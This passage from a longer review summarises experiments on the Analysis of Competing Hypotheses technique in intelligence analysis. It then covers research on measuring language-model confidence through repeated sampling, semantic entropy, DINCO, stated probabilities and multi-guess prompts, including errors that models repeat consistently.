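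ACH's one clear benefit was that analysts became much better at telling which clues were useful, but this did not lead to better probabilities. Among analysts who did not use ACH, those who were better at rating the clues also tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42), but this link almost disappeared among those who used it (−0.10). The researchers suggest that ACH makes people concentrate on one piece of evidence at a time and then gives them only a crude rule for combining the pieces. They had not predicted this result and recommend testing it again.

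### What normalizing the probabilities achieved

Correcting the totals afterwards helped far more than ACH did. The researchers normalized each analyst's four probabilities by finding the closest set that added up to 100%. This cut the average error across both groups by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15, and removed almost all of the difference between the groups. Dividing each probability by the total worked slightly better, with an error of 0.13.

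These improvements are less impressive when compared with two simple alternatives. An analyst who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of about 0.14, which is between the results of the two normalization methods. Using each tribe's share of the population as its probability would have given an error of about 0.10. Normalization mostly removed the excess probability and could not make up for the analysts' poor sense of which tribe was most likely.

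Averaging several analysts' answers helped more. After normalization, the average of all 50 analysts' probabilities had an error of 0.09, and groups of three gave most of the benefit. Averaging sets of random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, so the smaller error alone doesn't show that the group knew more than its members. But averaging the analysts' answers also steadily improved the ranking of the tribes, which averaging random numbers didn't do, so the analysts apparently had some real information that their individual mistakes obscured.

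### What the analysts actually did

Dhami and colleagues found that only five of the 25 analysts trained in ACH followed its rule of ranking the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, while 19 counted both supporting and opposing evidence. This departure was sensible, but it means the trial tested ACH as trained analysts use it rather than as Heuer designed it.

Organizations also change the method. In the British defence ministry's handbook, analysts score how likely each piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then add up the scores. Supporting evidence does count in this version, though adding scores is different from multiplying probabilities.

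The written work of analysts using ACH was in some respects less orderly than that of the other group, although ACH is meant to make reasoning more orderly. Only one of the 25 analysts using ACH applied the rating scale consistently across the clues, compared with four of the nine analysts in the other group whose scoring the researchers could check. The final conclusion matched the matrix for 16 of the 25 ACH analysts. In the other group, it matched the earlier reasoning for all 16 analysts whose work was clear enough to judge. Tied rankings were also more common with ACH (80% against 19%), partly because a five-point scale reduces precise percentages to a few categories.

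The researchers had told the control group to consider the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, name the most useful evidence and explain why they rejected the alternatives. Sixteen of those 25 analysts drew a matrix without being asked, and 14 of them laid it out in the same way as ACH. The trial therefore compared a formal matrix with a freer comparison of the same four hypotheses. It didn't test considering several hypotheses against considering just one, so it can't show that considering alternatives is useless.

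The trial's instructions also named all four tribes, so nearly everyone in both groups listed all four as hypotheses. A real analyst might never think of the right explanation, and the brainstorming in the first step of ACH is meant to prevent that. The experiment tested how well people weighed a complete list, but it didn't test whether ACH helps them write one.

In experiments by Kretz and colleagues (2012 and 2013) with 27 junior engineers, people using ACH did not consistently come up with more hypotheses than people using two other techniques. This is weak evidence, because the sample was tiny and neither of the other techniques was mainly a way of testing hypotheses.

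### Vaguer evidence and other groups

Real intelligence rarely comes as exact percentages from a perfectly reliable source, so *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with vaguer information. In the study, 227 Canadian graduates recruited online judged whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case included a background check that made one explanation "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants of varying reliability.

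The cases had no right answers, so the researchers checked whether participants' judgments agreed with their own reading of the evidence. Participants first said what probability they attached to each phrase and reliability rating, and the researchers calculated what those numbers implied about each suspect.

ACH didn't improve any of the measures. Across both groups, people favored the explanation that their own numbers implied in only 65% of cases. The probabilities they gave the two explanations added up to between 113% and 121% on average, depending on how strong the evidence was. People using ACH may also have been less consistent. When a case reappeared with the two explanations swapped, their answers differed by an average of 22 points, compared with 18 for the control group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

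Participants in both groups were also too cautious. Their own numbers implied probabilities that were an average of 33 points away from 50%, but the probabilities they gave were only 13 points away after normalization. They said something like 63% when their reading of the evidence justified 83%. ACH made no difference to this underconfidence either, and the usual argument for considering alternatives is based on the opposite problem, that people are too sure of one answer.

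When participants filled in the matrix, they tended to rate an informant's claim, such as that the suspect is a gang member, as more consistent with whichever explanation the informant named, even if they thought the informant was as likely to be wrong as right. A claim from such an informant should not favor either explanation. Evidence they considered this unreliable moved the scores about a third as much as evidence they considered certain. Filling in every cell of a matrix can thus let worthless information affect the scores.

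Redundant information can also have too much influence. Karvetski and Mandel describe another 2020 experiment, by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, in which people using ACH rated two perfectly correlated clues as if they were separate evidence. Making the overlap more obvious made this worse. The participants also judged the probabilities of three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Their answers were less coherent afterwards, and averages of several people's answers were less accurate.

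These experiments measured the quality of probabilities, but Heuer designed ACH mainly to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or overweight evidence that supports a favored hypothesis. Lehner and colleagues (2008) tested whether it does by presenting evidence in stages, so that people formed an opinion before seeing evidence against it. ACH reduced the bias in people without analysis experience but not in those with it, partly because the experienced group was less biased to begin with. It didn't appear to make either group more willing to change their minds. All these results are uncertain because the study had only 24 people, divided among four conditions.

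Whitesmith (2019) found that Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) did not reduce confirmation bias in an intelligence scenario or stop the order in which people saw the evidence from affecting how they interpreted it.

Maegherman and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test with 191 law students, who read about a criminal suspect and chose which further evidence to collect. Some learned ACH, while a control group read about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that could clear the suspect than incriminate him, and both thought his guilt less likely after seeing the new evidence. The two groups' ratings of his guilt did not differ before or after they saw that evidence. The students therefore showed no confirmation bias of this kind for ACH to correct, perhaps because the control group had read about bias. Only about a third of those who learned ACH said they had used the matrix.

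### Whether the matrix points the right way

People's judgments may even depend on whether the matrix lists hypotheses as columns or rows. In an experiment published in 2024, 161 people at a British university, mostly young women, compared two hypotheses using 12 pieces of evidence already rated for consistency with each. Some saw the hypotheses as columns, as in ACH, others saw them as rows, and others read the same information as text. The researchers set the ratings so that anyone who counted only supporting evidence would choose hypothesis A, while anyone who considered the opposing evidence would choose B.

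Most people chose B when the hypotheses were in rows, but most chose A with the ACH layout or the text. Putting hypotheses in rows may make it easier to take in all the evidence about one before moving on to the next. The layout did not affect whether people took account of the evidence's credibility. The findings need repeating with more hypotheses and with professional analysts.

The same researchers gave similar problems, in the ACH layout, to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets who had not learned ACH. The pattern of the participants' choices across the problems suggested how they were reasoning.

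| Evidence they relied on | Share of the group | Responded to changes in credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Both supporting and opposing | 66% | 98% |
| Supporting only | 19% | 73% |
| Opposing only, as in ACH | 15% | 33% |

Two-thirds of the analysts already used the balanced approach, and relatively few had the bias that ACH is meant to correct, so the technique had less to offer them. Those who happened to follow ACH's rule paid the least attention to credibility, but there were only nine of them and they had chosen the approach themselves, so this isn't enough to show that teaching the rule makes people ignore credibility.

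### The case for keeping ACH

Some research favors ACH. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes a 2000 paper in which Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found a significant advantage for ACH. Coulthart (2017) reviewed the evidence on 12 structured techniques and judged ACH effective, with highly credible support. But that review predates the trial with British analysts and the larger experiments that followed. Critics say that many of the earlier studies had very few participants or no proper control group, and that almost none measured the accuracy of people's judgments.

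*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), the latest overall assessment, is much less favorable. In it, Wilcox and Mandel identified six experiments, described in seven articles. They concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgments and may do harm, though parts of it might help, and they advised agencies not to make ACH compulsory. Mandel also worked on the trial with British analysts and both of the 2020 experiments, so the review is not an independent check on those results.

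Defenders of ACH can argue that problems about fictional tribes are unlike real intelligence work, where nobody supplies a complete set of hypotheses or exact percentages. The researchers accept that their task was artificial, but see no reason why ACH would work better on messier problems when it failed on an easier one. That is a good reply about weighing evidence, since real evidence is harder to rate, but a weaker one about the rest of the procedure. The task supplied all four hypotheses, so participants had nothing to gain from brainstorming and little to gain from looking for signs of deception. Those steps could be the most valuable parts of ACH when an analyst has overlooked the right explanation.

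Analysts could give up ACH and still use a structured technique. The one that Stromer-Galley and colleagues (2021) compared with more flexible support, for example, has no matrix and uses supporting evidence when ranking hypotheses. If it works well, that would support helping analysts organize their reasoning, but not using ACH's scoring rule. Analysts could also be trained in probability. In a 2015 study by Mandel, analysts gave probabilities for two possible answers and then chose one. Only 53% consistently chose the answer they had rated more probable, but 83% did so after brief training in Bayesian reasoning.

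The matrix might also be more useful to a reader than to the analyst who fills it in. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends it for controversial questions because it leaves a record of what the analyst considered, and two people who disagree can find the cell where their views differ. This benefit wouldn't appear in a trial where people work alone and nobody reviews their matrices. But the record helps a reviewer only if it reflects the analyst's actual reasoning, and nine of the 25 British analysts using ACH reached a final conclusion that did not match their matrix.

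## Inferring a model's confidence from alternatives produced in separate calls

People tend to remember their first answer to a question, so a second guess adds less if they make it straight away, as Vul and Pashler found. A language model keeps no memory between separate calls, so a researcher can ask it the same question ten times and get ten answers, none influenced by the others. If the answers differ, the researcher has a list of hypotheses without having asked for alternatives, and the amount of disagreement may be a guide to how far to trust the most common answer.

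### Measuring how much the answers differ

Suppose a model reads the notes on the patient with the swollen calf in ten separate calls. The researcher sets its temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, above zero so that the answers can vary. The model answers muscle strain six times, blood clot three times and skin infection once. Self-consistency measures confidence as the share of answers that match the most common one, so the confidence in a strain is 0.6.

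Counting matching answers is easy when the answer is a number or a letter. It is harder in free text, where "a blood clot in the leg" and "deep vein thrombosis" are the same diagnosis. A model could be sure of that diagnosis and still word it differently in each call. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that a model's word-by-word probabilities mix uncertainty about what is true with uncertainty about how to phrase it.

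Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*, deals with this by grouping sampled answers that mean the same thing and measuring how widely the probability is spread over the groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. "A clot in the left leg" entails "a clot in a leg", but the reverse is not true, so they go into separate groups. A second language model usually makes these judgments, which are good but imperfect. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), they scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on three measures of agreement with a human's grouping, where 1 is a perfect match.

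The spread is the entropy of the groups, where p is each group's share of the probability:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

Kuhn and colleagues calculate each group's share by adding up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in that group. A simpler version counts the answers instead. With counts of six, three and one, the three entropy terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which add up to about 0.90 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms). The table shows how the two measures differ.

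| Sizes of the groups | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Self-consistency depends only on the size of the largest group of answers, while entropy also depends on how the other answers are divided. But self-consistency is on the same scale as a probability, and entropy is not. An entropy of 0.90 has to be converted into a probability before anyone can tell whether it is overconfident, so researchers mostly use entropy to rank answers from most to least doubtful.

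### Showing a model its own samples

Another way to use the samples is to show them to the model. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked models whether a proposed answer was true or false and took the probability of "true" as the confidence, a measure called P(True). In one version, the prompt also listed five answers the model had sampled earlier. For example, the model might be asked whether James Monroe was the third president of the United States after seeing a list that included Thomas Jefferson twice and Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each.

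The extra samples significantly improved the models' judgment on questions with short answers. They helped less with code and full solutions to math problems, perhaps because long answers are harder to compare. The Brier score was best when the prompt contained both the samples and 20 worked examples of the task. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%.

This is an encouraging early result for considering alternatives, but it comes mainly from base models, which have learned only to predict text. The models people use have been trained further to follow instructions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six pairs of models, reading confidence from the probabilities of the answer options, and found that this further training raised ECE by an average of 13 points. Putting the question in chat format added almost three more points.

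Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, argue that a model shown all the candidates at once can use simple arithmetic to make its numbers add up, which hides whether its separate judgments were consistent. A form that rejects any total other than 100% can do the same with a person's judgments.

### When every sample repeats the same mistake

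All these methods rely on a model giving varied answers when it hasn't learned the correct one. Its answers often do vary, but a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time. The ten calls then give a self-consistency of 1 and an entropy of 0, as they would for a fact the model has learned well. In the terms used earlier for averaging two guesses, the errors have a correlation of 1, so more guesses don't help.

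Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these errors by sampling 15 more answers to each trivia or science question that a model had got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 answers meant the same as the original wrong one. Using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they then tested how well several methods could tell self-consistent errors from right answers, and did the same for the other errors.

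Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied from sample to sample. On self-consistent errors, which the model repeats across samples, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, about chance or worse. This drop is largely due to how the errors were selected, because semantic entropy measures disagreement between samples and self-consistent errors were chosen for having none. But P(True), which doesn't rely on disagreement, also did worse on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 compared with 0.67 to 0.85 on the others.

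Larger models don't seem to make fewer self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If this continues, a growing share of the errors in better models will be ones that sampling can't detect.

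*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, July 2026) shows how often this happens on hard questions. It analyzes 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples for each question. The table gives the results for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options, with Ding's percentages converted to errors per 100 majority answers.

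| Model | Answers with at least 80% agreement | Errors among them | Other answers | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62 | 22 | 38 | 26 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59 | 17 | 41 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77 | 37 | 23 | 15 |

Low agreement was a useful warning, since around two-thirds of the low-agreement answers in every row were wrong. High agreement was much less useful as a sign that an answer was right, especially for the full GPT-4.1, where 48% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. An overseer who trusted that model's high-agreement answers and checked the other 23 would find only 15 of its 52 errors. With the smaller model reasoning step by step, the same rule would find 25 of 42 errors but require 41 checks.

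GPT-4.1 was no more accurate than the mini version on these questions, but it gave the same answer more often across calls. Ding suggests that post-training may concentrate probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, though the audit doesn't establish the cause. A smaller check on Anthropic's models found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were less consistent, and 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

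The true error rates are probably lower than the audit's figures, because some of the questions appear to be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. Some of the agreement also came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same in every order on only 56% of them, and the mini version's on 35%. Anyone measuring self-consistency on multiple-choice questions should therefore shuffle the options between calls, so that a preference for a particular letter isn't mistaken for knowledge.

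Asking a different model can expose a mistake that the first model repeats, but the evidence on how well this works is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. In Ding's audit, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 questions they both got wrong, about twice as many as chance would predict.

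These findings are compatible because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, each with just three wrong options. In contrast, Tan and colleagues' models could give any answer, and the second model was often right. A second model can reveal many errors by disagreeing, but its agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models got the same six of the 46 questions in Ding's comparison wrong.

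Tan and colleagues also tried having a second model read the first model's answer instead of producing its own. They trained one detector on the internal activity of the model that had answered and another on the activity of the second model as it read. For Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions, combining the two detectors raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. This method requires access to the models' internal activity and answers already marked right or wrong, which most users don't have.

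### DINCO

Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method, Distractor-Normalized Coherence (DINCO), measures how confident a model is in each of several rival answers, even if the model would never have given most of them.

Their example is a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is. It might give 60% confidence that Kang was born in 1980 and, in a separate call, 60% confidence that Kang was born in 1990. These add up to 120%, so they can't both be right, and the first 60% means less than it appeared to. Wang and Stengel-Eskin call this suggestibility, since merely mentioning a claim raises the model's confidence in it. The physicians in Tel Aviv made a similar mistake when their separate estimates for one patient added up to 164%.

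DINCO first generates alternative answers, called distractors. If the model's word probabilities are available, DINCO uses them to find several likely answers that differ from one another. Otherwise it asks the model for a list. It then makes a separate call for each claim to get the model's confidence in it, so the model can't adjust one number to fit the others.

We can't just add up the confidences, because some claims may be duplicates and others may be compatible with the original answer. A small entailment model therefore gives each claim two weights, one that is lower if other claims on the list entail the claim and one that is lower if the claim doesn't contradict the original answer. The next table adds invented claims to the birth-year example.

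| Claim | Confidence | Combined weight | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang was born in 1980 (original answer) | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| Kang was born in 1990 | 60% | 1/2 | 30% |
| Kang's year of birth is 1990 | 60% | 1/2 | 30% |
| Kang was born in the 1980s | 70% | 0 | 0% |

The total is 120%, and dividing 60% by it gives 50%. Without the weights, the total would be 250% and the confidence in 1980 would fall to 24% only because the list was repetitive. In a test with Qwen3-8B, removing the weights raised the ECE of the normalized confidence from 0.17 to 0.36.

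DINCO also divides by the total of the confidences only when that total exceeds 100%, so normalizing never raises a confidence. If the model gives the answer 1980 a confidence of 30% and its only rival 10%, the 30% stays as it is. Dividing by their total would have raised it to 75%.

The last step averages the normalized confidence with self-consistency. If two of five sampled answers were 1980, self-consistency would be 40%, and the final confidence in 1980 would be 45%. The two numbers carry different information because the answer a model is most likely to give is often not the one it rates highest. For Qwen3-8B, these two answers matched on only 592 of 1,000 trivia questions.

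### Whether DINCO lowers the right answers' confidence too

Because of the safeguard, normalizing can lower a stated confidence but never raise it. If it lowered confidence by a similar amount for every answer, it would not help separate right answers from wrong ones. To check this, Wang and Stengel-Eskin added up Qwen3-8B's confidence over ten claims for each of the 1,000 trivia questions. The totals tended to be higher on questions the model had answered wrongly, so dividing by them should lower confidence more on those questions. AUROC rose from 0.817 for plain P(True) to 0.853 after normalizing and to 0.879 after averaging with self-consistency, which is good evidence that the correction is selective.

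They tested DINCO on three kinds of task:

- TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with three Qwen3 models and small models from the Llama and Gemma families.
- SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- Claims in biographies of 183 people, with Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B.

DINCO lowered ECE by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on SimpleQA compared with the best existing method for those tasks, which was to use the probability that the model assigned to its own answer. On the biographies, it lowered ECE by an average of 0.055 compared with self-consistency, the best existing method for that task. But DINCO did worse with the smallest Qwen3 model on TriviaQA, where ECE was 0.177 with DINCO and 0.104 with the probability of the model's answer.

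DINCO used ten calls in these tests, five to sample answers and five for distractors. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, it was better calibrated than self-consistency with 100 samples. DINCO needed 32% more computation than self-consistency with ten samples, while self-consistency with 100 samples needed 7.6 times as much as DINCO. More samples measure more precisely how often a model repeats an answer, but this doesn't help calibration if the model always repeats the same mistake.

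The results are less impressive when an overseer can see only a model's text, as is usually the case with commercial models. The text-only version of DINCO asks the model to list alternatives and uses the percentages it states.

| Model and test | Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | Self-consistency | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | DINCO | 0.089 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | DINCO, text only | 0.161 | 0.605 |
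| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | Self-consistency | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | DINCO | 0.088 | 0.762 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | DINCO, text only | 0.079 | 0.697 |

The text-only version improved calibration for both models but was worse than self-consistency at separating right answers from wrong ones. A person deciding which of GPT-4.1's answers to check first would do better to count how often the model gave the same answer across repeated samples. Even the full version didn't separate right from wrong answers better than the answer's probability alone, which had an AUROC of 0.800 for GPT-4.1 and 0.773 for Gemini.

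### Confidence in a model's own answers

Models tend to be more confident in their own answers than in the same answers from a user, which also affects these scores. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured this bias in a June 2026 study and added up each model's confidence over all four options of a question. Depending on how they asked for the model's confidence, the average total ranged from 135% to 243% when the options came from the user, and from 198% to 315% when each option in turn appeared as the model's own answer.

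OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, though it was smaller. Its confidence in its own answers was about 8 points higher when measured by P(True), 11 points higher when measured by stated percentages and 22 points higher when measured by phrases such as "somewhat high". The bias also appeared on math problems and questions without listed options.

One recommended method is to show the model its answer as if the user had written it, then ask how confident it is. This takes almost no extra effort and usually improves calibration, but it may not help much with finding errors. The model's bias toward its own answers was largely unrelated to whether they were right, so removing it seems closer to lowering confidence in all answers than to lowering it only in wrong ones.

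A method that compares rival answers should present them all in the same way. If a model doubles its confidence in every answer, dividing each figure by the total cancels the doubling. But suppose the model would give two birth years 60% each, and one gains 18 points because it is presented as the model's own answer. Dividing by the new total of 138% gives that year 57% and the other 43%, although the model has no more reason to believe one year than the other.

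### Agreement compared with stated confidence

Sampling takes several times as much compute as asking a model once how sure it is, so it is worthwhile only if it adds something. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on 17 tasks, using three open models that reason at length before they answer. They also tested the plain average of self-consistency and verbalized confidence, the number a model reports when asked. The table gives the average AUROC.

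| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Self-consistency, 8 samples | Both combined, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science and related subjects | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Combining self-consistency with stated confidence over two samples worked better than using either signal alone over eight. This is partly because two samples allow only two levels of self-consistency, 50% and 100%, which leaves most answers tied. Stated confidence breaks the ties, while disagreement between the samples can cast doubt on an answer that the model rated highly. Increasing the number of samples from two to eight improved the combination by only two to four more points. Del and colleagues did not measure calibration, because neither signal is reliable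 as a literal probability.

Combining stated confidence with agreement across samples did not reliably help in a smaller test with newer models. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three more samples. Averaging the two measures raised the AUROC to 0.973 for DeepSeek and lowered it to 0.926 for Claude, but both changes could be due to chance.

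The models made only nine and eight errors, so these figures are imprecise. Still, all three additional samples repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Claude's. Stated confidence also depended on how the prompt was worded. Asking for it in different words moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 80%, so an overseer who checked everything below 80% would check a somewhat different set of answers after a trivial change to the prompt.

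Other comparisons favor sampling. Ding tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions and found that self-consistency correlated with correctness at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), although the differences were well within the margin of error. In the multiple-choice tests by Terranova and colleagues, agreement among ten samples was better calibrated than a stated percentage.

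The choice of measure explains some of this disagreement. Terranova and colleagues' result concerns calibration, whereas the results that favor stated confidence mostly concern discrimination. The type of model probably matters too. Del and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model may already consider and reject several answers within a single reply, so additional samples add less information.

### Learning how much each report is worth

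If stated confidence ranks answers well but has the wrong scale, a researcher can correct the scale using questions with known answers. In *DirEAG*, Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026) do this while combining several samples. They ask a model the same math problem with five prompts, which range from urging caution to urging confidence, and collect an answer and a stated confidence each time. The method learns how to adjust the confidence from each prompt, then uses the adjusted values as evidence for the answers. It also adds a "none of these" entry in case every answer is wrong.

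Suppose three prompts give answer A with adjusted confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and two give answer B with 0.6 and 0.5. In a simple version, A, B and "none of these" each start with 0.1 units of evidence. A receives another 2.4 and B another 1.1. "None of these" receives the leftover confidence from all five prompts, which is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5, or 1.5.

| Entry | Evidence | Share of the total |
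|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 47% |
| B | 1.2 | 23% |
| None of these | 1.6 | 30% |

These shares are the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities that add up to 1. The full method also learns how much weight to give each prompt and how much evidence to assign to "none of these". Finally, it adjusts the largest share to match how often such answers were right on the practice questions.

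The "none of these" entry is calculated from the other reports, so the model doesn't have to be asked about it. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", even their largest model chose it too rarely. People made a similar mistake with "all other problems" in the fault trees. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the probability of "none of these" was higher when the right answer was missing from the five replies than when the method's chosen answer was right.

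Across three small open models and three sets of math problems, the method had a lower ECE than five-sample self-consistency in eight of nine comparisons. On the hardest problems, it reduced Qwen2.5 7B's ECE from 0.21 to 0.06. But only this method learned from practice questions, so the comparison doesn't show that the stated confidences helped. The prompts also seem to have lowered accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B got 45% of the hardest problems right with this method, compared with 56% when using the majority answer from five ordinary prompts.

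Xu and colleagues make a fairer comparison by testing their full method against a version that ignores the stated confidences, counts matching answers and applies the same final adjustment. The full method had a lower ECE in five of the nine comparisons and a higher ECE in four. Its AUROC was higher in six, usually by less than two points. When similar questions with known answers are available, most of the improvement in calibration seems to come from counting how many samples agree and checking how often answers with that level of agreement were correct on those questions.

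## Asking a model for several answers with probabilities in one reply

Instead of sampling repeated answers to a question and seeing whether they differ, a user can ask the model for several answers with probabilities in one reply. Given the notes on the patient with the swollen calf, a model might reply "muscle strain, 70%; blood clot, 20%; skin infection, 5%". This takes one call and produces a list that a person can read.

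A language model writes a reply one small piece at a time, and its input for each piece includes everything it has written so far. If its first guess is "muscle strain, 70%", those words are part of the input when it writes its second guess, "blood clot". This helps if the model keeps making the same mistake, because the second guess in a list has to differ from the first, while ten separate calls may all return "muscle strain".

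The probabilities also affect one another, because a model can lower its second number just to keep the total reasonable. DINCO, Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method, avoids this by using a separate call for each answer.

### Four guesses instead of one

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested this on the leading chatbots of the time in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They prompted each model for several best guesses and the probability that each was correct. They treated the guess with the highest probability as the model's answer. The idea came from psychological research on "considering the opposite", in which people think about why their first answer might be wrong.

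The main part of Koriat and colleagues' exercise was writing down a reason against one's answer. This prompt leaves that out, telling the model to give "ONLY the guesses and probabilities, no other words or explanation". It is closer to the task in Hu and Simmons' experiments, where people assigned a percentage to every possible outcome and usually became more confident. Asking the model for the best argument against its answer before asking for its confidence would be closer to Koriat's exercise.

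The table gives GPT-4's results on trivia (TriviaQA), school science (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The rescaled columns show scores after the researchers adjusted all the confidences with a single number, fitted on a fifth of the questions.

| Questions | Guesses | ECE | ECE, rescaled | Brier score, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1 | 0.024 | 0.038 | 0.084 |
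| TriviaQA | 4 | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.081 |
| SciQ | 1 | 0.201 | 0.084 | 0.165 |
| SciQ | 4 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.185 |
| TruthfulQA | 1 | 0.350 | 0.156 | 0.227 |
| TruthfulQA | 4 | 0.198 | 0.144 | 0.245 |

Asking GPT-4 for four guesses greatly reduced its calibration error on the science and misconceptions questions, where it was badly calibrated, and slightly increased it on trivia, where it was already well calibrated. A general drop in confidence would produce the same pattern. Rescaling, which adjusts all the confidences by the same rule, removed most of the advantage of four guesses. After rescaling, the Brier score on science and misconceptions was worse with four guesses, so asking for them had made either the answers less accurate or the confidences less informative.

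The order of the reply also suggests that comparing alternatives was not the main cause. In the version used for the table, the model writes its first guess, then the probability of that guess, and only then its second guess, so it rates its leading hypothesis before writing any alternative. Tian and colleagues also tried a version with ChatGPT in which the model wrote all its guesses first and gave the probabilities in a second round. On science questions, going from one guess to four cut ECE from 0.234 to 0.065 in the first version and from 0.340 to 0.130 in the second. The model may have worked out the alternatives internally before writing them, but the instruction alone to give four guesses seems to lower the first probability.

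In other early work, according to Jhang (2026) in *Hearsay or Fact?*, Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and that asking for several guesses with probabilities reduced calibration error.

### Making the probabilities add up to 100%

A prompt for several guesses doesn't require their probabilities to be consistent, so a model can give two rival answers 60% and 50%. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, instead asked models to reason about all the possible answers and give them probabilities that add up to 100%. For questions without listed options, the model also had to give a probability to "None of the above". The reply about the swollen calf might be 60% for a strain, 25% for a clot, 5% for an infection and 10% for "None of the above".

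They compared this with asking for one answer and a confidence level for it, and with asking for two guesses. The tests included three sets of multiple-choice questions, two of them medical, and two sets of open-ended questions, one on general knowledge and one on diagnosing patients. The table gives the results for the smallest and the most accurate of the four models in the main comparison.

| Model and questions | Prompt | ECE | AUROC |
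|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | One answer | 0.425 | 0.658 |
| | Two guesses | 0.393 | 0.655 |
| | Full distribution | 0.202 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-4B, open | One answer | 0.630 | 0.645 |
| | Two guesses | 0.570 | 0.640 |
| | Full distribution | 0.331 | 0.681 |
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | One answer | 0.263 | 0.648 |
| | Two guesses | 0.178 | 0.734 |
| | Full distribution | 0.136 | 0.760 |
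| GPT-4.1, open | One answer | 0.277 | 0.679 |
| | Two guesses | 0.186 | 0.705 |
| | Full distribution | 0.100 | 0.718 |

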